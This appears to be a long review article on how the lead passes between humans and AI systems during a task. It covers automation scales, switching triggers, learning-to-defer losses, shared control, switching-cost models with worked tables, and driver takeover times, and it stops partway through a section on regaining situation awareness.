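# Switching the Lead Between Humans and AI During a Task, and Who Answers for the Result

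## What it means for the lead to change during a task

People and AI systems now do many tasks together, and in some of them the lead changes before the work ends. A surgeon lets a robot steer an instrument and then takes back control. A tutoring program runs a lesson until the teacher steps in, and a software agent booking a trip stops to ask the user before it pays. Engineers have worked on parts of this subject since the 1970s. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have since joined them, because these changes affect how much people trust a machine, what skills they keep, and who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

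*Human–AI Handovers* (2026), which presents a four-state model of how authority passes between people and AI, describes a hypothetical hospital where a program screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. At first, the radiologist reviews the images the program flags, along with its confidence scores, and makes every diagnosis herself. An audit of 500 cases then shows that the program is 8 per cent more accurate than she is on routine images, where its confidence is above 0.95. From then on, the program's diagnosis of such an image goes into the record unless she overrides it within 60 seconds. Later, the program diagnoses an image with a confidence of 0.97, but the patient's health record shows a history of atypical presentations. A detector flags the case as unlike the training data, the software suspends the diagnosis, and the radiologist evaluates the case in full.

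The radiologist gives up and later regains the lead, which is the authority to decide the next step of a task and have it carried out unless someone objects. During the 60 seconds, the program therefore leads even though the radiologist can still stop it. A role switch is a change, during one task, in which party holds the lead. A handover is the process that carries out the switch, from the first signal until the new leader is in effective control. When the detector fires, the radiologist formally gets the lead at once, but the handover takes longer because she has to notice the alert, open the image and the health record, and work out why the program stopped. This delay matters less for an X-ray, which can wait, than for a car on a motorway or a patient on an operating table.

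Software can strongly influence a task without holding the lead. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed more than 460,000 women through breast screening at 12 German sites, where radiologists could choose to read with an AI-supported viewer. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another 8,032 examinations went to a consensus conference of radiologists although the software had tagged them normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. The radiologists kept the lead throughout because they could dismiss any alert or tag.

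*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, that gave the software more control. In the trial's AI arm, examinations that the software classed as low risk counted as normal, and radiologists read the rest. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software alone settled 19,917 examinations and passed on 11,384. For a single examination, this is a fixed division of labour, because a rule written beforehand decides who is in charge and nothing found during the reading changes it. If the task is the whole day's worklist, the lead does alternate, so whether the division counts as fixed depends partly on how the task is defined. In the chest X-ray story, the lead came back in the middle of a case because of something in that case.

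Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that AI work alone on tasks where risk and complexity are low, assist where they are moderate, and critique human decisions where both are high. They also distinguish between starting a task, overseeing it, and having ultimate authority over it, which the phrase "being in charge" tends to blur. The lead can change without changing who has ultimate authority. For example, the radiologist's employer may hold her accountable for the program's diagnoses whoever is leading.

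The literature also often distinguishes traded control from shared control. In traded control, the parties take turns having control, as with the X-rays. In shared control, human and machine inputs act at the same moment and combine. In a car with lane-keeping assistance, for example, the driver's hands and an electric motor both turn the same steering mechanism. *Human–AI Handovers* gives an office example, in which a fixed weighting scheme merges a welfare caseworker's observations with the score from a risk-prediction tool. One can ask who led at a given moment under traded control, but the question may have no clear answer under shared control.

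The other distinction is who starts the switch. Switching is adaptive when the system starts it and adaptable when the human does. In the X-ray story, the return of the lead is adaptive because the detector starts it. The detector's firing is a trigger, a measured condition that starts a role switch. If the radiologist had pressed a button to take the case back, the switch would have been adaptable. An adaptive switch can catch a person unprepared, while an adaptable one requires someone who is already busy to judge whether she should do the work.

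### The classic scales of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten degrees of computer autonomy. In the version reprinted in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the computer gives no help at level 1, suggests one course of action at level 4, and carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in time, at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether. The radiologist's 60-second window closely matches level 6. Before the audit, her hospital was at about level 4.

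Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000 by splitting a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action) and giving each its own level of automation. In the X-ray story, the program analyses the images from start to finish, and only the choice of a diagnosis and its entry in the record change hands.

Both schemes describe levels of automation but not how to move between them during a task. *Human–AI Handovers* observes that the 2000 taxonomy classifies what a machine does but does not cover when or how the level should change while the task is under way. A hospital can use the 1978 scale to establish that it is at level 6, but not to determine what should send a case back to level 4 or how the radiologist will find out that this has happened. Later work on adaptive automation addressed when to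 change levels, often using the operator's workload or fatigue as the trigger.

Gao and colleagues summarise a different objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. On a single ladder, more automation must mean less human control, but Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions. If he is right, a role switch need not be only a loss for the party that gives up the lead. For example, a program could take over more of the reading while the radiologist gets better means of stopping it.

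### Why switch at all

Suppose a doctor is right on 90 per cent of one kind of case and 70 per cent of another, a program has the opposite record, and the two kinds are equally common. Either one alone is right 80 per cent of the time. Sending each case to whichever party is better at it raises that to 90 per cent. Assigning cases by coin toss leaves it at 80, and sending each case to the worse party lowers it to 70. The whole gain therefore comes from sorting the cases well, and it has to outweigh the time and attention that switching takes and the risk it adds.

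Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated switching the lead between software and radiologists on stored German mammograms. On data from two screening sites not used to train the software, it found 84.6 per cent of the cancers, against 87.2 per cent for the average radiologist, and correctly cleared 91.3 per cent of the healthy women, against 93.4 per cent. They then let the software decide only the examinations on which it was confident and left the others to the radiologist. Compared with the radiologist alone, this raised the share of cancers found by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women cleared by 1.0 point. A party that is less accurate overall can evidently still be worth following on some cases. But the simulation took the software's confident verdicts as final and used the radiologists'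 original decisions for everything else, so nobody had to respond to an alert, and the results leave out any time or accuracy lost in switching.

The Spanish trial is a harder test because it ran prospectively. Radiologists did 63.6 per cent fewer readings in the AI arm, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The share of women called back for more tests also rose by 14.8 per cent, and the trial did not show that this rate was acceptably close to the standard one. All the women had the standard double reading in parallel, so none of them relied on the software.

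A simpler reason to move the lead is that the AI sometimes cannot do the job. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI system left 1,260 examinations (10.4 per cent) unread because they met its exclusion criteria, so someone else had to read them.

Against all this stands a large and rather discouraging body of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured results in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Compared with humans alone, the combinations did clearly better (g = 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74). Compared with whichever party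 did better alone, they did worse (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). The average hides a wide spread:

| Experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis | Combination against the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 |

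One set of experiments in the pool, by Cabrera and colleagues, illustrates the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to rely on the AI. If they are right, the people who most need to give up the lead are poor judges of when to do so, which would be an argument for adaptive switching wherever the AI is better at the task than the person.

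In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. The lead never moved in those systems, so these numbers mostly don't measure the effect of switching. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to human and machine in advance. Their average effect was g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to establish whether the effect is positive or negative.

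Newer and stronger AI has not changed the overall picture. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI again beat humans alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, combinations again did worse than the better of the two alone, by somewhat more than before (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This time, some division of labour between human and AI was associated with better results on both measures. That is mildly encouraging for changing the lead during a task, but the finding is exploratory, and giving each party its own subtasks differs from changing the lead when something unexpected happens.

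Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. When participants got both feedback and explanations from the AI, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.3, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain this result. Still, people probably need to find out when an AI is wrong to learn when to follow it.

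Back-and-forth work may also do better than one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with an AI model gained 16 to 24 percentage points over people working alone, even when the model scored below the typical person. Working alone is the easier standard to beat, however. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, the teams gained nothing on the items that the AI got wrong.

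Evidence on switching itself is thinner and mixed. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve average accuracy, because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. He proposes letting the AI read the cases on which it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians. By contrast, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians who weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams who handed the work on in sequence. Switching therefore makes sense arithmetically but is unproven as a general practice, and much depends on what triggers the switch and how the work is handed over.

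### Answerability, responsibility and liability

Accountability matters as well as performance, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss it and rarely test anything about it. *Human–AI Handovers* divides accountability into three obligations, following Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Answerability is having to explain and justify what one did, as when the radiologist tells a review board why she let a diagnosis stand. Responsibility is having had a duty to act well, such as her duty to check the image during the 60 seconds. Liability is having to pay or be punished, as when the hospital compensates a patient whose pneumonia went untreated. These obligations can fall on different parties. A hospital may pay for a mistake that only the radiologist can explain, and she may have to explain a mistake she had no real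 chance to prevent.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the lead changes during a task. Suppose a radiologist starts on a batch of X-rays and a program takes over the routine ones. A detector returns one image to her. She sees nothing unusual and sends it back for routine handling, and the program files it as normal, but the patient has pneumonia. The program led last, but nobody can fine it or call it before a review board. The radiologist gave up the lead before the final decision, relying on a confidence score she could not check. The manufacturer built the detector, and the hospital chose its threshold. Because the lead moved three times before the harm, it is unclear who should answer for it.

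## Deciding when the lead should change

Whether switching the lead is worth the disruption depends on how much better the new leader would do from that point on, which nobody can observe during the task. Designers therefore use triggers they hope will track this difference: the machine's confidence, the human's workload, measured performance, the risk of the next step, a fixed schedule, or a person's request. Each trigger tracks something slightly different, so any of them can prompt a switch at the wrong time or miss one that would help.

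### Triggers and how they misfire

Machine confidence is an easy trigger to set up, because most classifiers already attach a probability to each possible answer. The lead goes to the human when the highest probability falls below a threshold, or when the probabilities spread over many answers. Other detectors measure how far a case lies from the training data, as in the chest X-ray story. A confidence trigger fails when the machine is confident but wrong, because the lead isn't handed over. High uncertainty also doesn't show that the human would do better, since a blurred X-ray is hard for people too. If the program is right on 60 per cent of such images and the radiologist on 55 per cent, returning them to her lowers accuracy and takes more time. *Human–AI Handovers* acknowledges this problem and advises organisations to check that people do better on the cases they get back.

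Workload triggers rely on signals from the operator's body. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* used electrical brain activity to trigger automation in a realistic air traffic control setting. Such signals arrive continuously and don't interrupt the work. But the same physiological change may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor, as Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*. Adding sensors helps less than expected, because several can share the same fault and so appear to confirm each other. Even a correct workload reading doesn't settle whether to switch the lead, since a pilot can be working hard and flying well. In one comparison that Vogl cites, heart-rate triggers moved work between human and machine more often than performance triggers did, and the benefits varied from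 task to task. *Adaptive automation*, on distracted driving, uses eye movements instead, because they show where the driver is looking, while heart rate and skin conductance reflect only general arousal.

A trigger based on measured performance is closer to what matters. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested one on the kind of robot that searches collapsed buildings. The operator could steer with a joypad or click on a map and let the robot drive itself there. Software monitored the robot's performance and could switch between these two modes. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) defines the performance measure for this type of software as the gap between the robot's current motion and the motion an expert navigation planner would produce. In simulation,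 navigation was better when either the operator or the software could switch modes than when only the operator could. Operators also did better on a second task, rotating three-dimensional objects in their heads, and had a lower workload.

With a real robot, however, the operator and the software fought for control. The measure doesn't show why the robot is moving badly, so an operator who has stopped to look at something produces the same reading as one who is stuck. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) added information about the operator's state and intentions, which reduced both conflicts and collisions in a simulated disaster. Another objection is that performance triggers fire late. According to *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic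 Controllers*, a drop in performance becomes measurable only when the controller is already impaired.

A risk trigger fires when the possible harm passes a limit. The limit can be absolute, such as a given probability of death, or relative, such as the riskiest 1 per cent of past cases. That relative limit fires on about one case in a hundred, even if no case is dangerous. Both kinds of limit measure how much is at stake, but not whether the human or the AI would handle the case better.

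A fixed schedule needs no sensors. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* groups time on task and time of day with other triggers that would work the same way for any operator. The idea came from a worry about boredom. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* recounts that people who only watched for failures in an automated task soon performed badly, so designers gave them small manual jobs from time to time. But a fixed schedule isn't tied to the state of the task, so it may return control at the worst moment.

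The lead can also change at the person's own request, which makes the switch adaptable. People know things about their situation that no sensor picks up, but they don't always switch well. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied this with hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) chooses the move. Twenty-one club players each played a game with an AI partner of intermediate strength and picked their role before every move. They switched on 405 of 1,167 moves. A strong chess engine scored how much each move worsened the position, leaving out opening moves and games already decided. The average loss was 78.9 hundredths of a pawn on moves with a switch and 59.9 on the others. A model that allowed for differences between players estimated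 the increase at 28.8 per cent.

The switches may not have caused the worse moves, since players may have switched when they were confused. However, Nargund and colleagues checked one measure of how critical a position was, and it did not clearly differ before switches. In interviews, one player blamed a single early AI move, which lost a knight, for a lasting change in how he or she used the AI. Others took the hand role because they faced too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. The switches were also hard to predict. A classifier trained on gaze, timing and the state of the game scored 0.56 on a measure where guessing scores 0.39 and perfect prediction scores 1.

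### The Dynamic Authority Reversal model

*Human–AI Handovers* combines several of these triggers in the Dynamic Authority Reversal model, which Victor Frimpong, Charles Tawk and Agim Mamuti had presented at a congress in Rome in October 2025. The model's states depend on who proposes an action and who can carry it out if nobody objects.

| State | Who proposes | What has to happen before action | Example |
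|---|---|---|---|
| Human leads | Human, with advice from the AI | The human decides | A physician reads an AI's list of possible diagnoses and chooses a treatment |
| AI leads | AI | Nothing, unless the human monitor objects in time | A program trades within set limits while a risk officer watches |
| Co-leadership | AI | The human approves, or a written procedure merges both inputs | A tumour board combines its view with an AI's |
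| Mutual override | Either party calls a halt | The parties resolve the problem that caused the halt | A self-driving car makes a safe stop |

Four classes of trigger move the work between these states:

- **Data superiority** shifts authority towards the AI when it has outperformed a baseline, such as the human alone, by a set margin for long enough. The example given is a margin of 0.05 over 100 consecutive decisions or 24 hours.
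- **Contextual judgement** returns authority to the human when a case seems to need knowledge that the training data lack. The proposed measure is the model's own uncertainty.
- **Risk** halts the process or returns the lead to the human when possible harm exceeds a limit.
- **Ethics** does the same when a legal, professional or organisational rule applies, such as the need for a patient's informed consent. No margin of accuracy can outweigh it.

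After a halt the human leads by default, though the parties may also agree on another state.

Two safeguards limit how long a state lasts and how often it changes. A timer sets the longest a state can last before a human must review it, such as until the end of a shift, or 24 hours for a hospital inpatient. Short timers give more assurance but take more of people's time. The other safeguard, hysteresis, sets different thresholds for giving the AI the lead and for taking it back. In the model's example, the AI gains the lead when its measured advantage reaches +0.07 and loses it when the advantage falls to +0.03. A program 8 points more accurate than the radiologist would take over routine images and keep them if its advantage slipped to 5 points. At 3 points she would get them back, and she would keep them if the advantage then recovered to 5. With a single threshold at 5 points, small fluctuations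 could send the work back and forth every day. A committee sets the thresholds, and a log called the Reversal Register records each switch.

The model has no data to support it. *Human–AI Handovers* lists ten propositions for others to test, including that changing the lead during a task works better than fixed roles. Some weaknesses are clear without an experiment, such as the noise in a 100-decision window. If the program and the radiologist are each right on 90 per cent of images and their errors are independent, the measured difference over 100 images has a standard deviation of about 4 points, the full width of the hysteresis band. A program that is no better than the radiologist would seem at least 7 points better in roughly one batch in twenty. Over 500 images, the number in the hypothetical audit, this would almost never happen.

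Leaving the AI-led state is harder still. Once the program reads the routine images, the radiologist no longer diagnoses them, so the hospital stops collecting the figures it needs to compare her with the program. It could have her read a random sample in parallel, but the model doesn't include this step. None of the four trigger classes covers the human's condition, so the detector may return a case to a radiologist who is exhausted or busy with another patient.

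The states also overlap. Suppose the AI proposes a diagnosis and the radiologist must approve it before it enters the record. This counts as "human leads" under the model because she actively approved a recommendation, but it also counts as co-leadership because the AI proposed and a human had to approve. The distinction matters because the model places accountability on the human operator under human leadership and splits it under co-leadership. One could fix the overlap by asking whether she may act against the AI's advice. If she may, she decides the next step and therefore leads. The model also has no state for a human who proposes something for the AI to carry out, which is the normal arrangement with a software agent that books trips.

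### Learning to defer

The thresholds in this model come from a committee. Machine-learning researchers have instead tried to learn the decision from data, by training a classifier that either answers a case or passes it to a human, which they call learning to defer. This is the one-shot version of the switching problem, because the software treats each case separately, regardless of who handled the previous one.

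Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions. The classifier f gives an answer f(x) for a case x, and the rejector r gives 0 if the classifier's answer should stand and 1 if the case should go to the human. With y for the correct answer and m for the human's, the loss to minimise is

L = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

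Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is the team's error rate, which counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes on the cases it hands over. Designers can add a penalty for using the human's time.

The best possible rule is to defer when the classifier's most probable answer is no more likely to be right than the human's. For example, a classifier that is 60 per cent sure should keep a case that the human would get right 55 per cent of the time, but one that is 95 per cent sure should hand over a case that the human would get right 99 per cent of the time. A plain confidence threshold anywhere between 60 and 95 per cent gets both cases wrong because it doesn't account for how the human's accuracy varies between kinds of case.

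Training on L directly is impractical, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The software gives every answer, including "defer", a positive score s, and the scores add up to 1. On a training case the loss is

−log s(y) − 1{m = y} · log s(defer).

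Training always pushes the classifier towards the correct answer. The second term also rewards deferring, but only if the human got the case right; otherwise it is zero. When the loss is at its minimum, the scores are proportional to the probabilities that each answer is right and that the human is right, so comparing them reproduces the best rule.

If the classifier can represent any pattern, it can be trained alone and its accuracy compared with a separate estimate of the human's. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case where this seemingly simpler approach fails. The data fall into two groups, the human is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only draw a straight line. When the classifier is trained alone, its line is fitted to both groups and separates the answers in neither. If the classifier and rejector are trained together, the line can be fitted to the smaller group while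 the rejector sends the larger one to the human.

Later work has extended the method to several experts and to numerical predictions, and has also found flaws in it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, even with a single expert, some of the substitute losses do not guarantee that training will find a perfect division of labour when the chosen type of model allows one. A more practical limit is that the method needs records of the human's past decisions. It also assumes that the human stays as good as those records suggest, although people may work differently when they see only the cases that the software passes on.

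### Blending instead of switching

Learning to defer gives every case to one party. When the task is a continuous movement, designers can avoid that choice and combine the inputs:

u = w · u_human + (1 − w) · u_machine.

In shared control, the command u that reaches the robot is a weighted average of the human's command and the machine's. The human's weight, w, ranges from 0, where the machine has full control, to 1, where the human does, so there is no abrupt transfer. But the average of two reasonable commands can be useless. If w is one half and the human steers left around an obstacle while the machine steers right at the same speed, the sideways commands cancel and the robot keeps going towards the obstacle.

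Somebody also has to set w, which means deciding how to divide control at each moment rather than when to switch it. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (Li, Bowman and Zhang, 2020) found that researchers had followed contradictory rules. Many gave the robot more weight as it neared the target, because by then it is clearer which object the person wants. Some gave it less, because small errors in locating the target matter most at close range. The paper's model multiplies confidence about which object the person wants by confidence about where that object is, so the robot gets the most weight in the middle of the movement and the person regains most of it near the end.

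They compared the three rules on a robotic arm that had to bring a screwdriver to one of six bolts. In simulation, the rule that favoured the robot near the target succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time when the robot had the bolt's position slightly wrong, because the arm got stuck at the wrong spot. In 370 trials with ten people, that rule's success rate fell as low as 37 per cent in two of the four conditions. The combined rule succeeded most often and got the best ratings. It beat the rule that reduced the robot's weight near the target by only 6 per cent on average, though it was also faster. The task was easier than real remote operation, since participants did not have to control depth. People coped better with the worst rule than the simulated operators had, probably because they found ways to steer around the false target. The stuck arm shows how blending can hide a change of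 lead, because the machine effectively takes over as w approaches 0 and no signal marks the change.

### Putting a price on the switch

If only one party can have control at a time, the rule for choosing who leads should include a penalty for switching. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, treat deferral as a sequence of decisions and add up three penalties at every step: one for the action taken, one for having the chosen party in control, and an extra one if control has just changed hands. Their algorithm learns how each party behaves over repeated runs, and they prove that its average shortfall against the best possible switching policy shrinks towards zero. They tested it only in simulated driving. They also assume in the mathematics that people act the same way however often control switches, and that a human who is assigned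 control takes it.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) drops the last assumption. In its model, the machine is in charge and a human supervises. At each step, the human can do nothing or try to take over, and the machine can carry on or request a handover. If the human tries to take over without a request, the takeover happens only with probability p, the override propensity, which measures how likely a human who should override the machine is to do so. If the machine has requested a handover and the human responds, the transfer is certain.

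Let V_M be the expected cost of the rest of the task if the machine stays in charge, and V_H the cost if the human takes over. Their difference, D = V_M − V_H, is the extra future cost of leaving the machine in charge. Moving to take over costs the human h in attention and effort, and requesting a handover costs the machine a. The four combinations then cost:

- V_M if neither party acts
- V_M + a if the machine makes a request and the human does nothing
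- pV_H + (1 − p)V_M + h if the human overrides without a request
- V_H + h + a if both act, which is an agreed handover.

Subtracting V_M from each gives the cost relative to doing nothing:

| | Machine carries on | Machine requests a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Human does nothing | 0 | a |
| Human moves to take over | h − pD | h + a − D |

An unanswered request is never better than doing nothing. An override is better than doing nothing when D is greater than h/p. An agreed handover is better than doing nothing when D is greater than h + a, and it is better than an override when D is greater than a/(1 − p).

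Suppose h = 2 and a = 1. An attentive supervisor with p = 0.9 should override once D passes about 2.2, and should choose an agreed handover instead only once D passes 10. An inattentive supervisor with p = 0.2 should never override, because overriding beats doing nothing only when D is above 10, and an agreed handover is already the best option once D passes 3.

| D | Override, p = 0.9 | Override, p = 0.2 | Agreed handover | Best if p = 0.9 | Best if p = 0.2 |
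|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +1 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 5 | −2.5 | +1.0 | −2 | Override | Agreed handover |
| 12 | −8.8 | −0.4 | −9 | Agreed handover | Agreed handover |

The dividing line is p = h/(h + a), here two thirds, where all the cut-offs coincide. A supervisor above that line can sometimes do without a request from the machine. One below it needs a machine that asks. (When a software agent should interrupt its user is a related problem with its own rules.)

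This conclusion depends on two assumptions in the table. The first is that the human incurs h even when the override doesn't happen. If she incurred it only when she actually took over, the net loss from an override would be p(h − D), and with p = 0.2 it would be the best choice for D between 2 and 3.25. Above that, the agreed handover would still win, so the advice would still hold in a slightly weaker form. The second, more serious assumption is that a request can always secure the human's response, however distracted she is. If requests worked only half the time and still took the same effort from both parties, an agreed handover would have to save more than 6, not 3, to be better than doing nothing.

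The cut-offs here come from the table of costs because Banik and Hovakimyan's printed policy does not always match it. The two differ when a/(1 − p) is below h/p, as it is for the inattentive supervisor. With p = 0.2, the printed policy calls for an agreed handover when D is between 1.25 and 10, although at D = 2 a handover costs 1 more than doing nothing. Above D = 10 it calls for an override, although at D = 12 an override would save only 0.4 and a handover would save 9.

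### Hysteresis from switching costs alone

The same reasoning applies when the human is in charge. Both must agree to hand the lead to the machine, and the handover takes h + a, so it is worthwhile only if the machine would save more than that. In the example, the lead therefore passes by agreement to the human when D is above +3 and to the machine when D is below −3, and whoever has it should keep it in between. This band follows from the h + a that switching takes, so no separate rule is needed to stop the lead from flipping back and forth, and the band disappears if h + a is zero. An attentive supervisor narrows it a little because she can override the machine from D = 2.2.

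This band extends to both sides of zero, but the thresholds in *Human–AI Handovers*, +0.07 and +0.03, are both above zero, where the AI is more accurate. The AI therefore loses the lead while it is still up to 3 points more accurate. If switching is equally disruptive in both directions, the disruption cannot justify this. A hospital could defend it as a deliberate preference for human leadership, perhaps for accountability, but *Human–AI Handovers* presents the gap between the thresholds only as a way to prevent oscillation.

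### Estimating p, and the quadrotor test

To use the rule, a designer needs to know p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it by counting how often the human overrides the machine when it is in charge and has not requested a handover. That count includes moments when no override was needed, so a supervisor who sensibly leaves a good machine alone would get a low score and look inattentive. Banik and Hovakimyan also offer a running estimate, which multiplies the old value by a factor λ and adds 1 − λ whenever an override occurs. With λ = 0.9, ten steps without an override would take the estimate from 0.9 to about 0.31, even if none was needed. A sound estimate would have to count only moments that called for an override, and somebody would have to identify those independently. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that p combines trust, mental load and the importance of the task without modelling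 any of them, whereas some planning methods treat trust as a separate hidden variable.

They tested their policy on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height. Both "human" and machine were control programs. The human one corrected errors fast at a high cost, and the machine one slowly at a low cost. The switching costs were h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, which puts the dividing line at p = 0.6. Banik and Hovakimyan set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end, and gave the policy these values. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the results were:

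| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banik and Hovakimyan's policy | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human whenever the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The policy's cost was 6 per cent lower than with the human always in charge and 11 per cent lower than with the machine always in charge. The paper's conclusion puts these reductions at 35 and 47 per cent, which contradicts its own table. A simple performance trigger did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but the trigger switched about half as often as their policy, so bad timing is a more likely explanation. They also tested only one error threshold, and a better one might have closed some of the gap.

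The paper's policy may also have room for improvement. In the early steps, with p at 0.3, the paper describes the human as trying to override without a request from the machine. That is never the best choice in its table of costs when p is below 0.6. The simulation therefore seems to have followed the printed policy. It involved no human participants, and the costs were known in advance. The descent lasted three seconds, and each successful change of control took effect at the next tenth of a second.

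## What happens during a handover

The simulated human in the quadrotor test took control within a tenth of a second. A real person has to notice the signal, turn to the task, work out what is happening, take the controls and settle into steady performance. Most measurements of these steps come from driving studies, usually in simulators where an automated car signals the driver to take over. A surgeon or a teacher goes through similar steps, but the timings may be quite different.

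The steps don't always come in that order. Drivers often take the wheel before they understand the traffic around them, so a driver who takes over quickly may be ready or may be reacting to the situation without fully understanding it.

### The signal

A handover usually starts with a takeover request, such as a beep, a light or a vibrating seat, which can come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations where their lane-keeping failed. In these tests, one car issued the request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

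Handovers often happen without a request. In cars with partial automation, the driver supervises throughout and steps in when they see fit. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed the 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed the car ahead. When drivers braked or steered, 65.6 per cent of them had started before the automation disengaged. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how the car's software reacts to the pedal and the wheel. Even so, the handover often starts before the logged time of the role switch.

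### Shifting attention

A driver may be busy with something else when a request to take over arrives. For the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers had 97 people each take eight simulated motorway drives. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while they watched a film, played Tetris, read, did a puzzle, drank, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. It then beeped and showed a visual alert.

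People put magazines down easily, and their takeover times were fairly consistent. With phones, they often carried on with the film or game after they started driving, so their takeover times looked good even though their attention was still divided. Some people needed more than the ten seconds allowed by the rules for Britain's first approved self-driving system. Even putting the lid back on a pen could delay them. Hardly anyone used the mirrors to see what was around the car.

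Drivers' eyes also return to the road gradually. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to get back to watching the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving.

### Regaining situation awareness

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The higher levels take longer to reach. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road, then reproduced the layout of the traffic. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the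 other cars were moving relative to their own. In other research, drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of a hidden or developing hazard. People in simulated scenarios took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over.

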